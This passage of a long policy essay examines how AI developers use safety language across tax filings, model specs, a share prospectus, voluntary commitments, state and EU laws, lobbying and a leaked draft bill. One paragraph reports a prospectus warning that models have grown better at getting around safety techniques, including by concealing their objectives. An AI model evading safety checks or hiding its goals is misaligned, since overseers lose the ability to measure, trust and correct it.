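The most important finding is that the companies spread responsibility widely but were vague about accountability. Google asked governments and civil society for guidance, described companies and developers as the front line against bad actors, and warned that users might trust AI more than they should. OpenAI wanted policymakers and AI companies to work together on governance, and Anthropic urged governments to act promptly. Everyone gets a share of the work of preventing harm. De and colleagues distinguish this from accountability, which they define as the obligation to explain and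 justify harm that has happened. They found little in the documents about who would face consequences if a model hurt someone.

This finding is fairly robust, because the search terms included "accountability". But they left out "liability", and the search could easily have missed contracts and terms of service, where a company is most likely to say who pays for damage.

The second finding is that the companies emphasised their own committees and policies, and supported regulation as long as it was limited. Anthropic wanted rules to be as "surgical" as possible, while Google warned governments that badly designed liability laws might blame the wrong people or hold back innovation. Third, the companies listed a wide range of dangers, from biased answers to biological weapons, and described a continuous cycle of testing, monitoring and feedback to manage them.

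The other three findings concern how the companies made their case. They presented themselves as uniquely qualified to handle the dangers. OpenAI, for example, argued in its charter that it had to be at the cutting edge. The companies also described safety as a global task with no end. OpenAI gave "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab" as a reason to release its systems gradually and learn from how people used them. De and colleagues think that such language gives companies room to fail.

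Finally, the companies relied on comparisons. Google imagined a robot barista that threw the cup because it had to deliver coffee as fast as possible. Anthropic compared testing AI to monitoring radiation at nuclear power stations and to flight-testing new aircraft. Khlaaf and Myers West would object that regulators set the safety limits for reactors and aircraft.

De and colleagues' interpretations are often plausible, but their approach makes it hard for a company to look good. They interpret a company's reliance on its own safety committee as consolidating power, and suggest that inviting outsiders may be symbolic. They treat Anthropic's request for "surgical" rules as resistance to regulation, although Anthropic called for prompt government action in the same document. They also define safety to include equal access, inclusion and accountability, so a company that writes only about preventing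 harm falls short by definition.

The study can't show that the meaning of "safety" changed, because De and colleagues collected the documents at a single point in 2025. It also can't show how much of the companies' writing is about safety, because they found the documents by searching for "safety" and related words. Answering both questions would require comparable documents from different years.

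### The mission statement in OpenAI's tax returns

OpenAI's tax returns are a useful record of how it describes its mission, because American non-profits have to do so on the same form every year. The tax authorities can use the answer to check whether an organisation still deserves its exemption, so it matters more than an ordinary slogan. In *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, Willison (2026) compared the wording in every return from 2016 to 2024.

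| Tax year | What the mission statement includes about safety |
|---|---|
| 2016 to 2020 | OpenAI wants to "help the world build safe AI technology". |
| 2021 | OpenAI's own goal is to "develop and responsibly deploy safe AI technology". |
| 2022 and 2023 | OpenAI keeps the 2021 wording and adds that it will build AI that "safely benefits humanity". |
| 2024 | Nothing |

OpenAI dropped its references to safety from the mission statement between its last two tax returns. In its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2023, which Sam Altman signed in November 2024, the mission statement includes both "safely" and "safe AI technology". In the 2024 return, OpenAI shortened the mission to one sentence, "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". Altman signed that return on 17 November 2025, so the new wording dates from the end of 2025, not 2024.

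OpenAI added "safely" to the mission statement only in its tax return for 2022, just before its public use of safety language rose sharply, and removed it two returns later. Fortune (2026) incorrectly reported that the word had been in every previous return. Removing "safe AI technology" was a bigger change, since some version of that phrase had been in the mission statement for eight years.

Further down the 2024 return, OpenAI's description of its work for the year still refers to AI that "safely benefits humanity", and mentions its new safety committee and its support for alignment research. The previous year's description mentioned safety research but not alignment. A word count of the whole form could therefore miss the change that made the news.

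Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor of management at Tufts University, noted that the deletion coincided with OpenAI's transformation into a business more focused on profit. Altman signed the return the month after the company completed its restructuring. But OpenAI may just have been making its documents consistent, since its 2018 charter had described the mission in almost the same words as the shortened version. The restructuring better explains why OpenAI also deleted its promise to work "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", which would have been hard to justify to its new shareholders.

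The returns show that OpenAI changed an official statement, and roughly when. They don't show who proposed the edit or why, whether OpenAI's safety work changed in the same month, or whether the earlier wording had ever affected that work.

### A Model Spec without "safety" among its values

OpenAI's Model Spec publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised it around five values, which it listed in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The list does not include the words "safety" or "alignment".

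Even alongside the deletions from the tax return, the new headings are weak evidence of a retreat. In an earlier version, OpenAI had put its rules against helping people cause harm under the heading "Stay in bounds", so the new headings did not replace one called "safety". Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that harm minimisation includes respecting "firm safety boundaries". OpenAI also filed its announcement under "Safety" on its website. Seven months earlier, OpenAI had written in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that AI should be "fair, safe, and freely available".

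In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new versions of the spec and found them similar in philosophy and practice. The main new criticism was that many of OpenAI's examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

The first value is close to Paul Christiano's "intent alignment". OpenAI calls faithfulness to human intent the foundation of its approach, and wants models to understand people's intentions and values in situations that their instructions don't cover. The company has kept much of Christiano's idea at the centre of the document without using the movement's word, "alignment", as the heading. Counting how often the word appears in the Spec would probably underestimate how much of the original concept remains.

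But the people whose intent counts don't have equal authority. OpenAI sets the outer limits, developers who build on its models work within those limits, and users rank below both. The Spec also describes only the model that OpenAI wants, and David Krueger would point out that this doesn't prove training produced it.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic filed its share prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October. On the opening pages, the company tells prospective investors that its unusual legal structure reflects its "commitment to artificial intelligence ("AI") safety and responsibility". As a public benefit corporation, it must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and against its stated public purpose, which is to develop and maintain advanced AI in a "responsible" way so that humanity benefits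 in the long run.

Anthropic uses the word "safety" to describe its commitment but "responsible" in its legal purpose. Only "responsible" is part of what the law requires the company to balance, though the difference may not matter much in practice, since both words are vague and a court would have to interpret either one. "Safety" also appears in the description of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have expertise in AI safety and other subjects.

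Further into its S-1, Anthropic uses much stronger language. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that the company spends about 94 of roughly 300 pages on risks and that it warns its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Developers' safety frameworks mostly refer to catastrophic risk, so it is striking that Anthropic used "existential" in a document for investors. The company also says that no single insurer, and possibly not even the whole insurance industry, could cover the worst accidents.

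Anthropic also uses "alignment" in something like its original sense. It tells prospective shareholders that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result". It adds that misaligned models could undermine its safety research, since models now do a growing share of it.

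Readers disagreed about how candid this was. Nolan called the warnings perhaps the wildest that any company had made before going public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought Anthropic had played down the danger by mentioning existential risk only briefly and without saying who would cause it, treating alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem, and trying to sound like a normal business. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complained that the company wrote at great length about what could go wrong for shareholders but said little about the risks to everyone else.

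All three reactions make sense given what a prospectus is for. Investors can sue a company that leaves out an important risk, so lawyers tend to include every danger they can think of. Warning about extinction may therefore protect Anthropic more than it hurts the company, and shouldn't be treated as a sacrifice. Disclosure rules also explain Chakravorti's complaint. They require a company to describe threats to its shares, so a danger to the public belongs in the prospectus mainly if it could also hurt the business. Still, a false statement in a prospectus can have legal consequences that one in a blog post usually does not, so it is reasonable to believe that Anthropic regards these dangers as real possibilities. The warning doesn't show that the company is doing enough about them.

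The prospectus also describes a dispute with the US government, which wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, including mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused, and in February 2026 President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using its technology. The Department of War then declared Anthropic a risk to its supply chain. Anthropic warns investors that the dispute could do it "significant reputational harm" however the courts rule, and that customers may delay or decide against purchases. The refusal is better evidence of how Anthropic behaves than its stated commitment to safety, because the company kept to a limit on the use of its models after the government had punished it.

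## What the commitments required, in practice and in law

Outsiders can judge a company's behaviour most easily when it has promised something definite. In July 2023, seven developers made eight promises to the White House. The seven were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. These were the first major commitments that leading AI companies had made to a government. The companies promised to:

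1. test their models for dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, using both their own staff and outsiders;
2. share information about risks with governments and with one another;
3. protect the weights of unreleased models from thieves;
4. reward outsiders who find flaws in their systems;
5. help people recognise AI-generated sound and images;
6. report publicly on what their models can do, where they fail and how people should use them;
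7. study AI's risks to society, including bias and loss of privacy;
8. use AI on problems such as climate change and cancer.

The first three promises cover major concerns of the AI safety movement, while the seventh is closer to the concerns of AI ethics. None of the eight requires a company to take any particular action if its tests go badly.

The July text applied only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", which included GPT-4 and Claude 2. Like the Frontier Model Forum's first definition of a frontier model, it covered no model that anyone could use at the time, and a company could have ignored it when releasing a model slightly less powerful than the leader's. In September the White House changed the text so that each company's promises applied to models more powerful than its own best one.

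The promises were supposed to last until regulation covered the same subjects. The White House created no way to monitor them and no penalty for breaking them.

### How sixteen companies scored

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the commitments' own words. The seventh promise, for example, became four questions about whether a company empowers its trust and safety team, advances safety research, advances privacy and protects children. Two researchers independently scored every company, using only what it had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 answers, and the whole team discussed the rest.

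| Company | Score | First signed | In the Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | July 2023 | Yes |
| Anthropic | 80% | July 2023 | Yes |
| Google | 77% | July 2023 | Yes |
| Microsoft | 73% | July 2023 | Yes |
| Amazon, Meta | 67% each | July 2023 | Yes |
| IBM | 53% | September 2023 | No |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | 50% each | September 2023 | No |
| Cohere | 43% | September 2023 | No |
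| Inflection | 37% | July 2023 | No |
| Adobe, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 37% each | September 2023 | No |
| Apple | 13% | July 2024 | No |

The average was about 53%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17% and eleven scores of zero. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, which doesn't fit its scores for individual companies.) A zero may only mean that a company said nothing, since publishing security details could help a thief. Wang and colleagues accept this, but note that at least one company had published evidence on each of the three security questions.

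Some high scores also mean little. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, many because they made no models that produce either. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which it would have done anyway to sell the models. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with child protection groups, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting images of abuse.

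The companies differed more clearly on the questions closest to the movement's concerns. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had tested for all the dangers on the list, and only they had agreements to share non-public information with the government. Yet OpenAI, which came first overall, lost points for not adequately reporting its model's limitations or suitable uses.

All six members of the Frontier Model Forum outscored all ten other companies. Most of them earned a point for sharing information about risks just by being members, but that was one question out of 30, or just over three percentage points, so it explains little of the gap. The members' products may explain more of it, because several of the other companies mostly use models that somebody else trained, and promises about model weights hardly apply to them.

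The scores can't show whether signing changed anything, because nobody knows what the companies would have done otherwise. Wang and colleagues recommend that future signatories publish a report after six months describing what they did to meet each promise.

### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit hosted by Britain and South Korea. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* lists Mistral AI, Samsung and China's Zhipu among them, so this group was much less American than the White House's group. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) later added other organisations, and Longterm Wiki puts the total at 20.

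AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists three outcomes. Companies should manage the risks of their models, be accountable for managing them, and be open with outsiders about how they do it. To achieve the first outcome, each company had to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable. Total Telecom's *UK puts AI safety in the spotlight at the AI Seoul Summit* reports that each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not reduce the risks enough.

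That last promise, a pause commitment signed by companies on three continents, went much further than anything in the White House list. But each company chose its own thresholds, and could withhold information if publishing it would increase the risk or reveal too much commercially sensitive material. Nobody had the power to inspect a company that claimed to be within its limits.

There was already reason to doubt that companies would keep such promises without enforcement. At Bletchley Park six months earlier, four developers had agreed to let governments test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites an April 2024 Politico report that three of the four had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute pre-release access. When the magazine asked whether voluntary commitments were enough, the British government replied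 that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

The deadline was the easiest promise to check. Every signatory was supposed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind already had one when they signed. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in the first ten days of that February. Elon Musk's xAI posted a draft that applied only to future models and promised a revised version within three months, but took six months to publish it. Several signatories, including Mistral, published nothing in time.

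Meeting the deadline is little evidence of a framework's quality. The Future of Life Institute has outside experts grade developers in its AI Safety Index. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. No company got higher than a D for its plans to prevent extinction or permanent loss of control. The Institute is a campaign group and chose the criteria, so a company could fairly object that the index grades developers against the movement's demands. But those demands are the right standard for judging whether the movement got what it asked for.

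### Two disputed promises

In July 2023, the same month as the White House commitments, OpenAI announced a Superalignment team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. The team had four years to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI said it was dedicating 20% of "the compute we've secured to date" to the problem.

Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI broke up the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had come second to "shiny products". Fortune, citing unnamed sources, reported that the team had never received close to its 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly refused its requests for more compute.

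Sam Altman replied that Leike was right and the company had "a lot more to do". That summer, after senators asked about the promise, OpenAI said it had committed at least 20% of its computing resources to safety over several years. It said it had always meant the commitment to cover safety work across the whole company.

OpenAI has a point about the team, because the original announcement promised the computing power to a problem, not a department. But the problem was "superintelligence alignment", and in its reply OpenAI replaced this with "safety", which can include filtering a chatbot's answers or watching for fraud. A company could use 20% of its computing power for safety in that sense and almost none for superintelligence alignment. The base of the percentage also changed. The announcement promised a fifth of what OpenAI had secured by July 2023, which was a fixed amount, while the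 reply referred to a fifth of its computing resources, which would grow as the company bought more chips. OpenAI has not published figures that would let anyone check either version.

The dispute over Google was about timing. On 25 March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without a model card, a short document describing a model and its safety tests. Google had promised the White House that it would report publicly on significant new models. The company said that the release was experimental, that it had tested the model internally, and that it would publish a card when the model became generally available.

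Google published a short card about three weeks later and a longer technical report at the end of April. In an August letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI, 60 British politicians accused Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google said it was keeping the commitments and that the model had gone through rigorous checks, including some by outside testers.

People could use Gemini 2.5 Pro for weeks before they could read about its safety tests, which defeats much of the purpose of reporting. It is harder to show that Google broke its commitments. The Seoul text set no deadline for reports on individual models, neither set of commitments specified whether an experimental release counted, and Google did eventually publish. The case mostly shows how much a company can gain from an undefined term, since Google decided for itself when its model was no longer experimental.

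### The chemical industry's code

The chemical industry had tried something similar. In the 1980s its reputation collapsed, especially after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. In 1989 its American trade association launched Responsible Care, a programme of ten principles and six codes covering more than 100 management practices. Every member had to adopt it.

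Responsible Care required companies to carry out certain activities but not to achieve particular results. The pollution code, for example, required an "ongoing reduction" in waste but set no amount, so a company could comply by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress every year. One of the association's board members described its approach as a velvet glove with no iron fist. The association could expel members, but had never done so by the time of the study that made the programme famous.

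In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox compared the programme's members with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996, using data on 3,606 plants. American law required both members and non-members to report their plants' emissions of toxic chemicals. King and Lenox gave more weight to chemicals for which the government treated smaller spills as emergencies, so one pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then calculated the expected emissions for a plant of a given size and type, and scored each plant on how far its emissions were above or below that figure.

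Companies that polluted more than expected for their size and type were more likely to be members of the programme. In the main comparison, members improved more slowly than non-members, but the gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies. They were therefore cautious about claiming that the programme did harm, but more confident that it had not made members improve faster. Toxic emissions from the industry as a whole fell by nearly half over the period, which a trade association could easily have presented as proof of success.

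In AI, members of the industry body did better than non-members, but Wang and colleagues counted what companies had published, while King and Lenox measured pollution. If King and Lenox had counted written policies instead, Responsible Care's members would presumably have done very well. Nobody has a measure of the danger from AI models comparable to the one for pollution, and the companies produce most of the evidence about that danger.

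King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the nuclear power industry's own safety body, which had a government regulator behind it and seems to have worked much better. They suggest that self-regulation needs outsiders who can find out what companies are doing and penalise them. The chemical industry later moved in this direction. By 2002 it had replaced the old codes and added a security programme with third-party checks, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*. King says in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that a federal report credited the study with directly helping to improve the programme.

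### What the laws require

The laws of California, New York and the European Union add some of what Responsible Care lacked. They set deadlines, allow fines and require developers to report certain things. But they mostly let developers decide how much danger is too much.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended | EU, AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What the public sees** | A safety framework from each large developer, and a report with every new frontier model | Much the same as in California | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where needed to reduce risk |
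| **What only officials see** | Regular summaries of the risks from models that the company uses internally | Much the same as in California | The full framework, and a report on each model before it goes on the market |
| **Deadline for reporting a serious incident** | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | Two to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| **Largest fine** | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
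| **Start** | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025 for duties, August 2026 for fines |

SB 53 would have settled part of the argument over Gemini 2.5 Pro, because it requires the report no later than the model's deployment. It makes an exception for models that a company shares mainly to develop or evaluate them. Google could have cited that exception, but would have had trouble applying it to a model that anyone could use.

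Most importantly, a large developer in California must now follow its own framework. Before 2026, a company that ignored its safety policy risked only embarrassment, but now the state's attorney general can take it to court. A company also can't make false or misleading statements about its catastrophic risks or how it manages them, unless the statements are reasonable and made in good faith.

But each company writes its own framework. SB 53 lists the subjects it must cover, such as thresholds, safeguards, security for model weights and the use of outside evaluators, but sets no minimum standard for any of them. A developer can weaken its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic could therefore have removed its pause commitment under SB 53 by explaining why, and it did give its reasons when it removed the commitment.

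Making promises enforceable also gives companies a reason to promise less. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a complaint by Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode that Anthropic was the first developer to write a separate, weaker framework for legal compliance, and that this framework contains nothing binding about models the company uses only internally. Dario Amodei defended the arrangement as necessary for flexibility. OpenAI now has a separate legal framework too. California can enforce the commitments in these frameworks, but not those in the more ambitious policies that the companies prefer to talk about.

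California's fines are also small. A large developer has more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the maximum fine for one violation is less than 0.2% of that. The fine alone would not deter a company that expects to make much more from an early release, although a lawsuit from the state could drive away customers and investors.

The European code comes closest to ARC Evals' original scheme. A company that signs it agrees to go ahead with developing or selling a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable, and to set out in advance how it will decide this. It must also bring in independent evaluators, unless its model is similar to one already shown to be safe or it can't find qualified ones. The company still sets the criteria, but officials see the full reasoning and can challenge it.

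Signing the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is optional. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed it, xAI accepted only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. Companies that don't sign must still obey the AI Act and show in some other way that they comply.

None of these laws creates the licences that Anderljung and colleagues considered in 2023. Starting in 2027, California will publish a yearly summary of the incidents that developers report under SB 53, which may eventually provide something closer to the pollution data that King and Lenox used. But the summary will leave out the companies' names, so nobody could use it to tell careful developers from careless ones.

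### What developers lobbied for

The vetoed SB 1047 was much stricter than SB 53. It would have barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and required them to hire outside auditors and keep the ability to shut their models down. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that such rules should come from the federal government and that the bill might drive companies out of California.

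Anthropic asked for changes that would limit the state's power to sue a developer before any harm had happened and would drop a planned new agency. Legislators agreed to much of this, and Amodei then told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain.

SB 53, which followed a year later, did not ban risky releases or require audits. Anthropic endorsed it before the legislature's final vote. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat developers as complying with state rules if they had already signed the European code or a testing agreement with the federal government.

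In a reply to Calvin that Mowshowitz reproduces, Amodei said that Anthropic had played a "key role" in SB 53 when that was politically dangerous, and that it had argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. The endorsement set Anthropic apart from its main rivals. But the law mostly required Anthropic to do what it was already doing, while companies with no safety framework had to write one.

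New York followed a similar course. The legislature's original RAISE Act also forbade releasing models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban and replaced most of the text with California's.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills up to June 2026, finds that the strictest ones failed while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. Companies may have captured the rules, or legislators may have copied practices they knew to be workable, as Paul Christiano hoped they would. The details of SB 1047 somewhat favour the first explanation. Outside audits were workable enough for several developers to have tried versions of them, but they disappeared from the Californian law.

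### The fight over state laws

From 2025, the industry's main goal in Washington was preemption, meaning a federal law that overrides state laws. In summer 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI rules from a budget bill. Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republicans tried again that November. In December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal state laws.

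Companies and their leaders also put money into elections, and developers that share the safety movement's vocabulary have backed opposing sides on regulation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz backed Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict state rules and campaigned against Alex Bores, the sponsor of the RAISE Act. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side.

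The government's attitude shifted in 2026, after Anthropic announced a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (Axios, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May to let officials test their models. In August, the White House and the leading companies settled on a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models, which the White House kept private. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller developers were unhappy about the secrecy. It also means that nobody outside the process can score the framework as Wang and colleagues scored the 2023 commitments, which were vague but public.

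In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. It would require developers to be open about their models and have outsiders audit them, and it would override some state laws. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) says the wording could preempt all three state laws on frontier developers. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* notes that the auditing duties and the broadest limits on states would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them.

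Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, thought the draft was the best federal safety framework anyone had proposed, but would do more harm than good unless Congress narrowed the preemption. He therefore argued in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) for fixing the draft rather than abandoning it.

Some of the lobbying was less visible. *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* (Shaw, 2026) reported that about a dozen congressional aides had flown to Austin at the industry's expense and met executives and lobbyists from Google, Nvidia and other companies that wanted Congress to override state rules. The trip doesn't prove that anyone changed the bill, but the movement's organisations had far less money for this kind of access.

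Anthropic took a different public position, asking Congress in June not to block state AI laws unless it also passed a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks, according to the Miami Herald's *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws*.

In July, Obernolte and his colleagues introduced the core of their draft as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists the bill's main requirements as model cards, risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with heavier duties for larger developers. The audit requirement would go beyond anything in SB 53.

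### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026, Politico obtained a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to a few congressional offices. Anthropic confirmed that the draft was genuine and said it turned the proposals the company had been promoting since June into legal language.

The draft AI safety bill that Anthropic reportedly pitched to Congress would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion of damage. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says the danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control.

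The figures come from California's SB 53, which uses them to define the risks developers must plan for. Anthropic's bill instead used them to limit when the government could act, so a risk of 40 deaths would not have been enough to stop a model. The word "imminent" limited the government further, because many of the dangers the movement fears would be hard to prove until it was too late.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, thought Anthropic's draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Both would require outside evaluators, but Anthropic's bill set no standards or licences for them and let them certify themselves. Developers could also choose and pay their own evaluators. Bullock expected evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and "least bothersome" audits.

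Under the bill, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to stop a model, and the court would owe no deference to the department or to the evaluators. The court would have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Calvin, who said the bill made him "viscerally angry", pointed out that it did not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving a dangerous model in use.

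The draft would also have overridden the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, and prevented state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department could never have set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so Congress would have had to pass a new law each time the rules fell behind the technology. Hashim did find some of the draft's provisions, including its rules on security, on models that escape containment and on automated AI research, better than those in the FRONTIER Act.

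Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, answered the criticism within days, in a reply that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said that the draft left out some things Anthropic wanted, that courts should guard against abuse of a power as great as halting a model, and that some members of Congress would not support any bill without preemption. He promised to revise the wording so that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model. He also thought it was probably time to reconsider the thresholds.

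Anthropic had a particular reason to fear abuse, since the government had declared it a supply-chain risk only months earlier. Mowshowitz takes that danger seriously but thinks the draft should have let the government stop a model first and argue in court afterwards. Cimino had compared the court procedure to emergency action on workplace hazards, and Mowshowitz replied that some mistakes with frontier AI may be impossible to undo.

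Amodei later told Calvin that the company could have handled the draft better, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that the company would change it. The movement therefore still had some influence over Anthropic, but only because somebody leaked the text. The episode makes it harder to accept Amodei's account of SB 53 without seeing what Anthropic asked for in private. In June the company had said publicly that only a rigorous federal law could justify overriding the states. Several people who had wanted such a law judged that Anthropic's own bill did not meet that standard.

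### The position in December 2026

Congress has not passed a federal law on frontier AI. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached a full House vote by mid-September (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and will take control in January. Smith thinks this could bring a federal standard but will not end the differences between states (2026, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*).

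Until then, SB 53 remains in force in California, and New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. In Europe, the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since August. The companies' 2023 commitments to the White House also still stand, at least on paper. President Trump cancelled Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody formally withdrew the commitments.

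## Did the movement's frame win, or was it captured?

In May 2023 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center published another short text, *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". It accuses the company of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could concentrate power and escape human control. It also says Anthropic has quietly weakened its pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation while using "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public.

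The signers complain that Anthropic repeats the movement's warnings and profits from doing so, not that it ignores them. This amounts to an accusation of capture, though they don't use the word.

### What the signers agreed on

*AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), the Center's newsletter, reported that more than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November. Many came from the AI safety movement, including David Krueger, Nate Soares of MIRI and Mark Nitzberg of the Center for Human-Compatible AI. Other signers usually oppose the movement. Émile Torres campaigns against effective altruism and longtermism, and Guillaume Verdon founded a movement that wants AI to advance as fast as possible. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center, as saying that "People in this coalition disagree on almost everything".

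The wording made this possible, because a safety researcher can read "self-serving regulation" as a complaint that Anthropic wants weak rules, and an accelerationist can read it as a complaint that Anthropic wants strict rules that hurt smaller companies. The signers also propose no remedy beyond rejecting Anthropic's attempt to gather power. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, did propose one in the institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026). He asked Anthropic to stop working towards AI that builds its own successors, and to push for a law that would make its competitors stop too. Verdon would presumably not have signed a statement that made those requests.

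The signatures are therefore good evidence that people with very different views distrust Anthropic's safety reputation, but not that they share the movement's fears. Some signers also have their own business interests. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company, and Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face.

The charge of hypocrisy rests on a fairly long record. The Future of Life Institute notes that in 2023 Anthropic publicly warned about using advanced AI in AI research while promising investors, in a leaked presentation, a "next-gen algorithm for AI self-teaching". By 2026 the company was openly delegating more and more of its development work to AI. The word "quietly" is less fair. Anthropic explained at length why it removed its pause commitment, though the word does suit the confidential draft bill it showed to congressional offices.

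The signers acknowledge that Anthropic's rivals are in the same race, but they single out Anthropic because it alone presents itself as a safety company. Holding a company to its own standard is reasonable. But if critics punish only the companies that talk about safety, other companies may learn to stop talking about it.

### The race to the top

Dario Amodei had answered much of this in October, after Nathan Calvin of Encode listed nine things Anthropic had done that were hard to reconcile with its stated beliefs. Mowshowitz reproduces the exchange. Amodei calls Anthropic's strategy a "race to the top", in which the company shows how to build AI responsibly and so raises the standard for the whole industry. He says this works far better if the company is at the frontier.

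He then listed actions from the previous year that he said had been commercially costly and good for safety. Most of the costs are real, though some of the actions also benefited the company in other ways.

| Action | Likely cost to Anthropic | Reason to discount it |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting SB 53 and other state laws | Political risk when regulation was unpopular | SB 53 mostly required what Anthropic already did |
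| Strict filters on biological questions | Less useful answers for some legitimate customers | An attack that involved Claude would also have been terrible for business |
| Delaying Mythos, a model unusually good at hacking | Lost or postponed sales | The same concern about blame applies |
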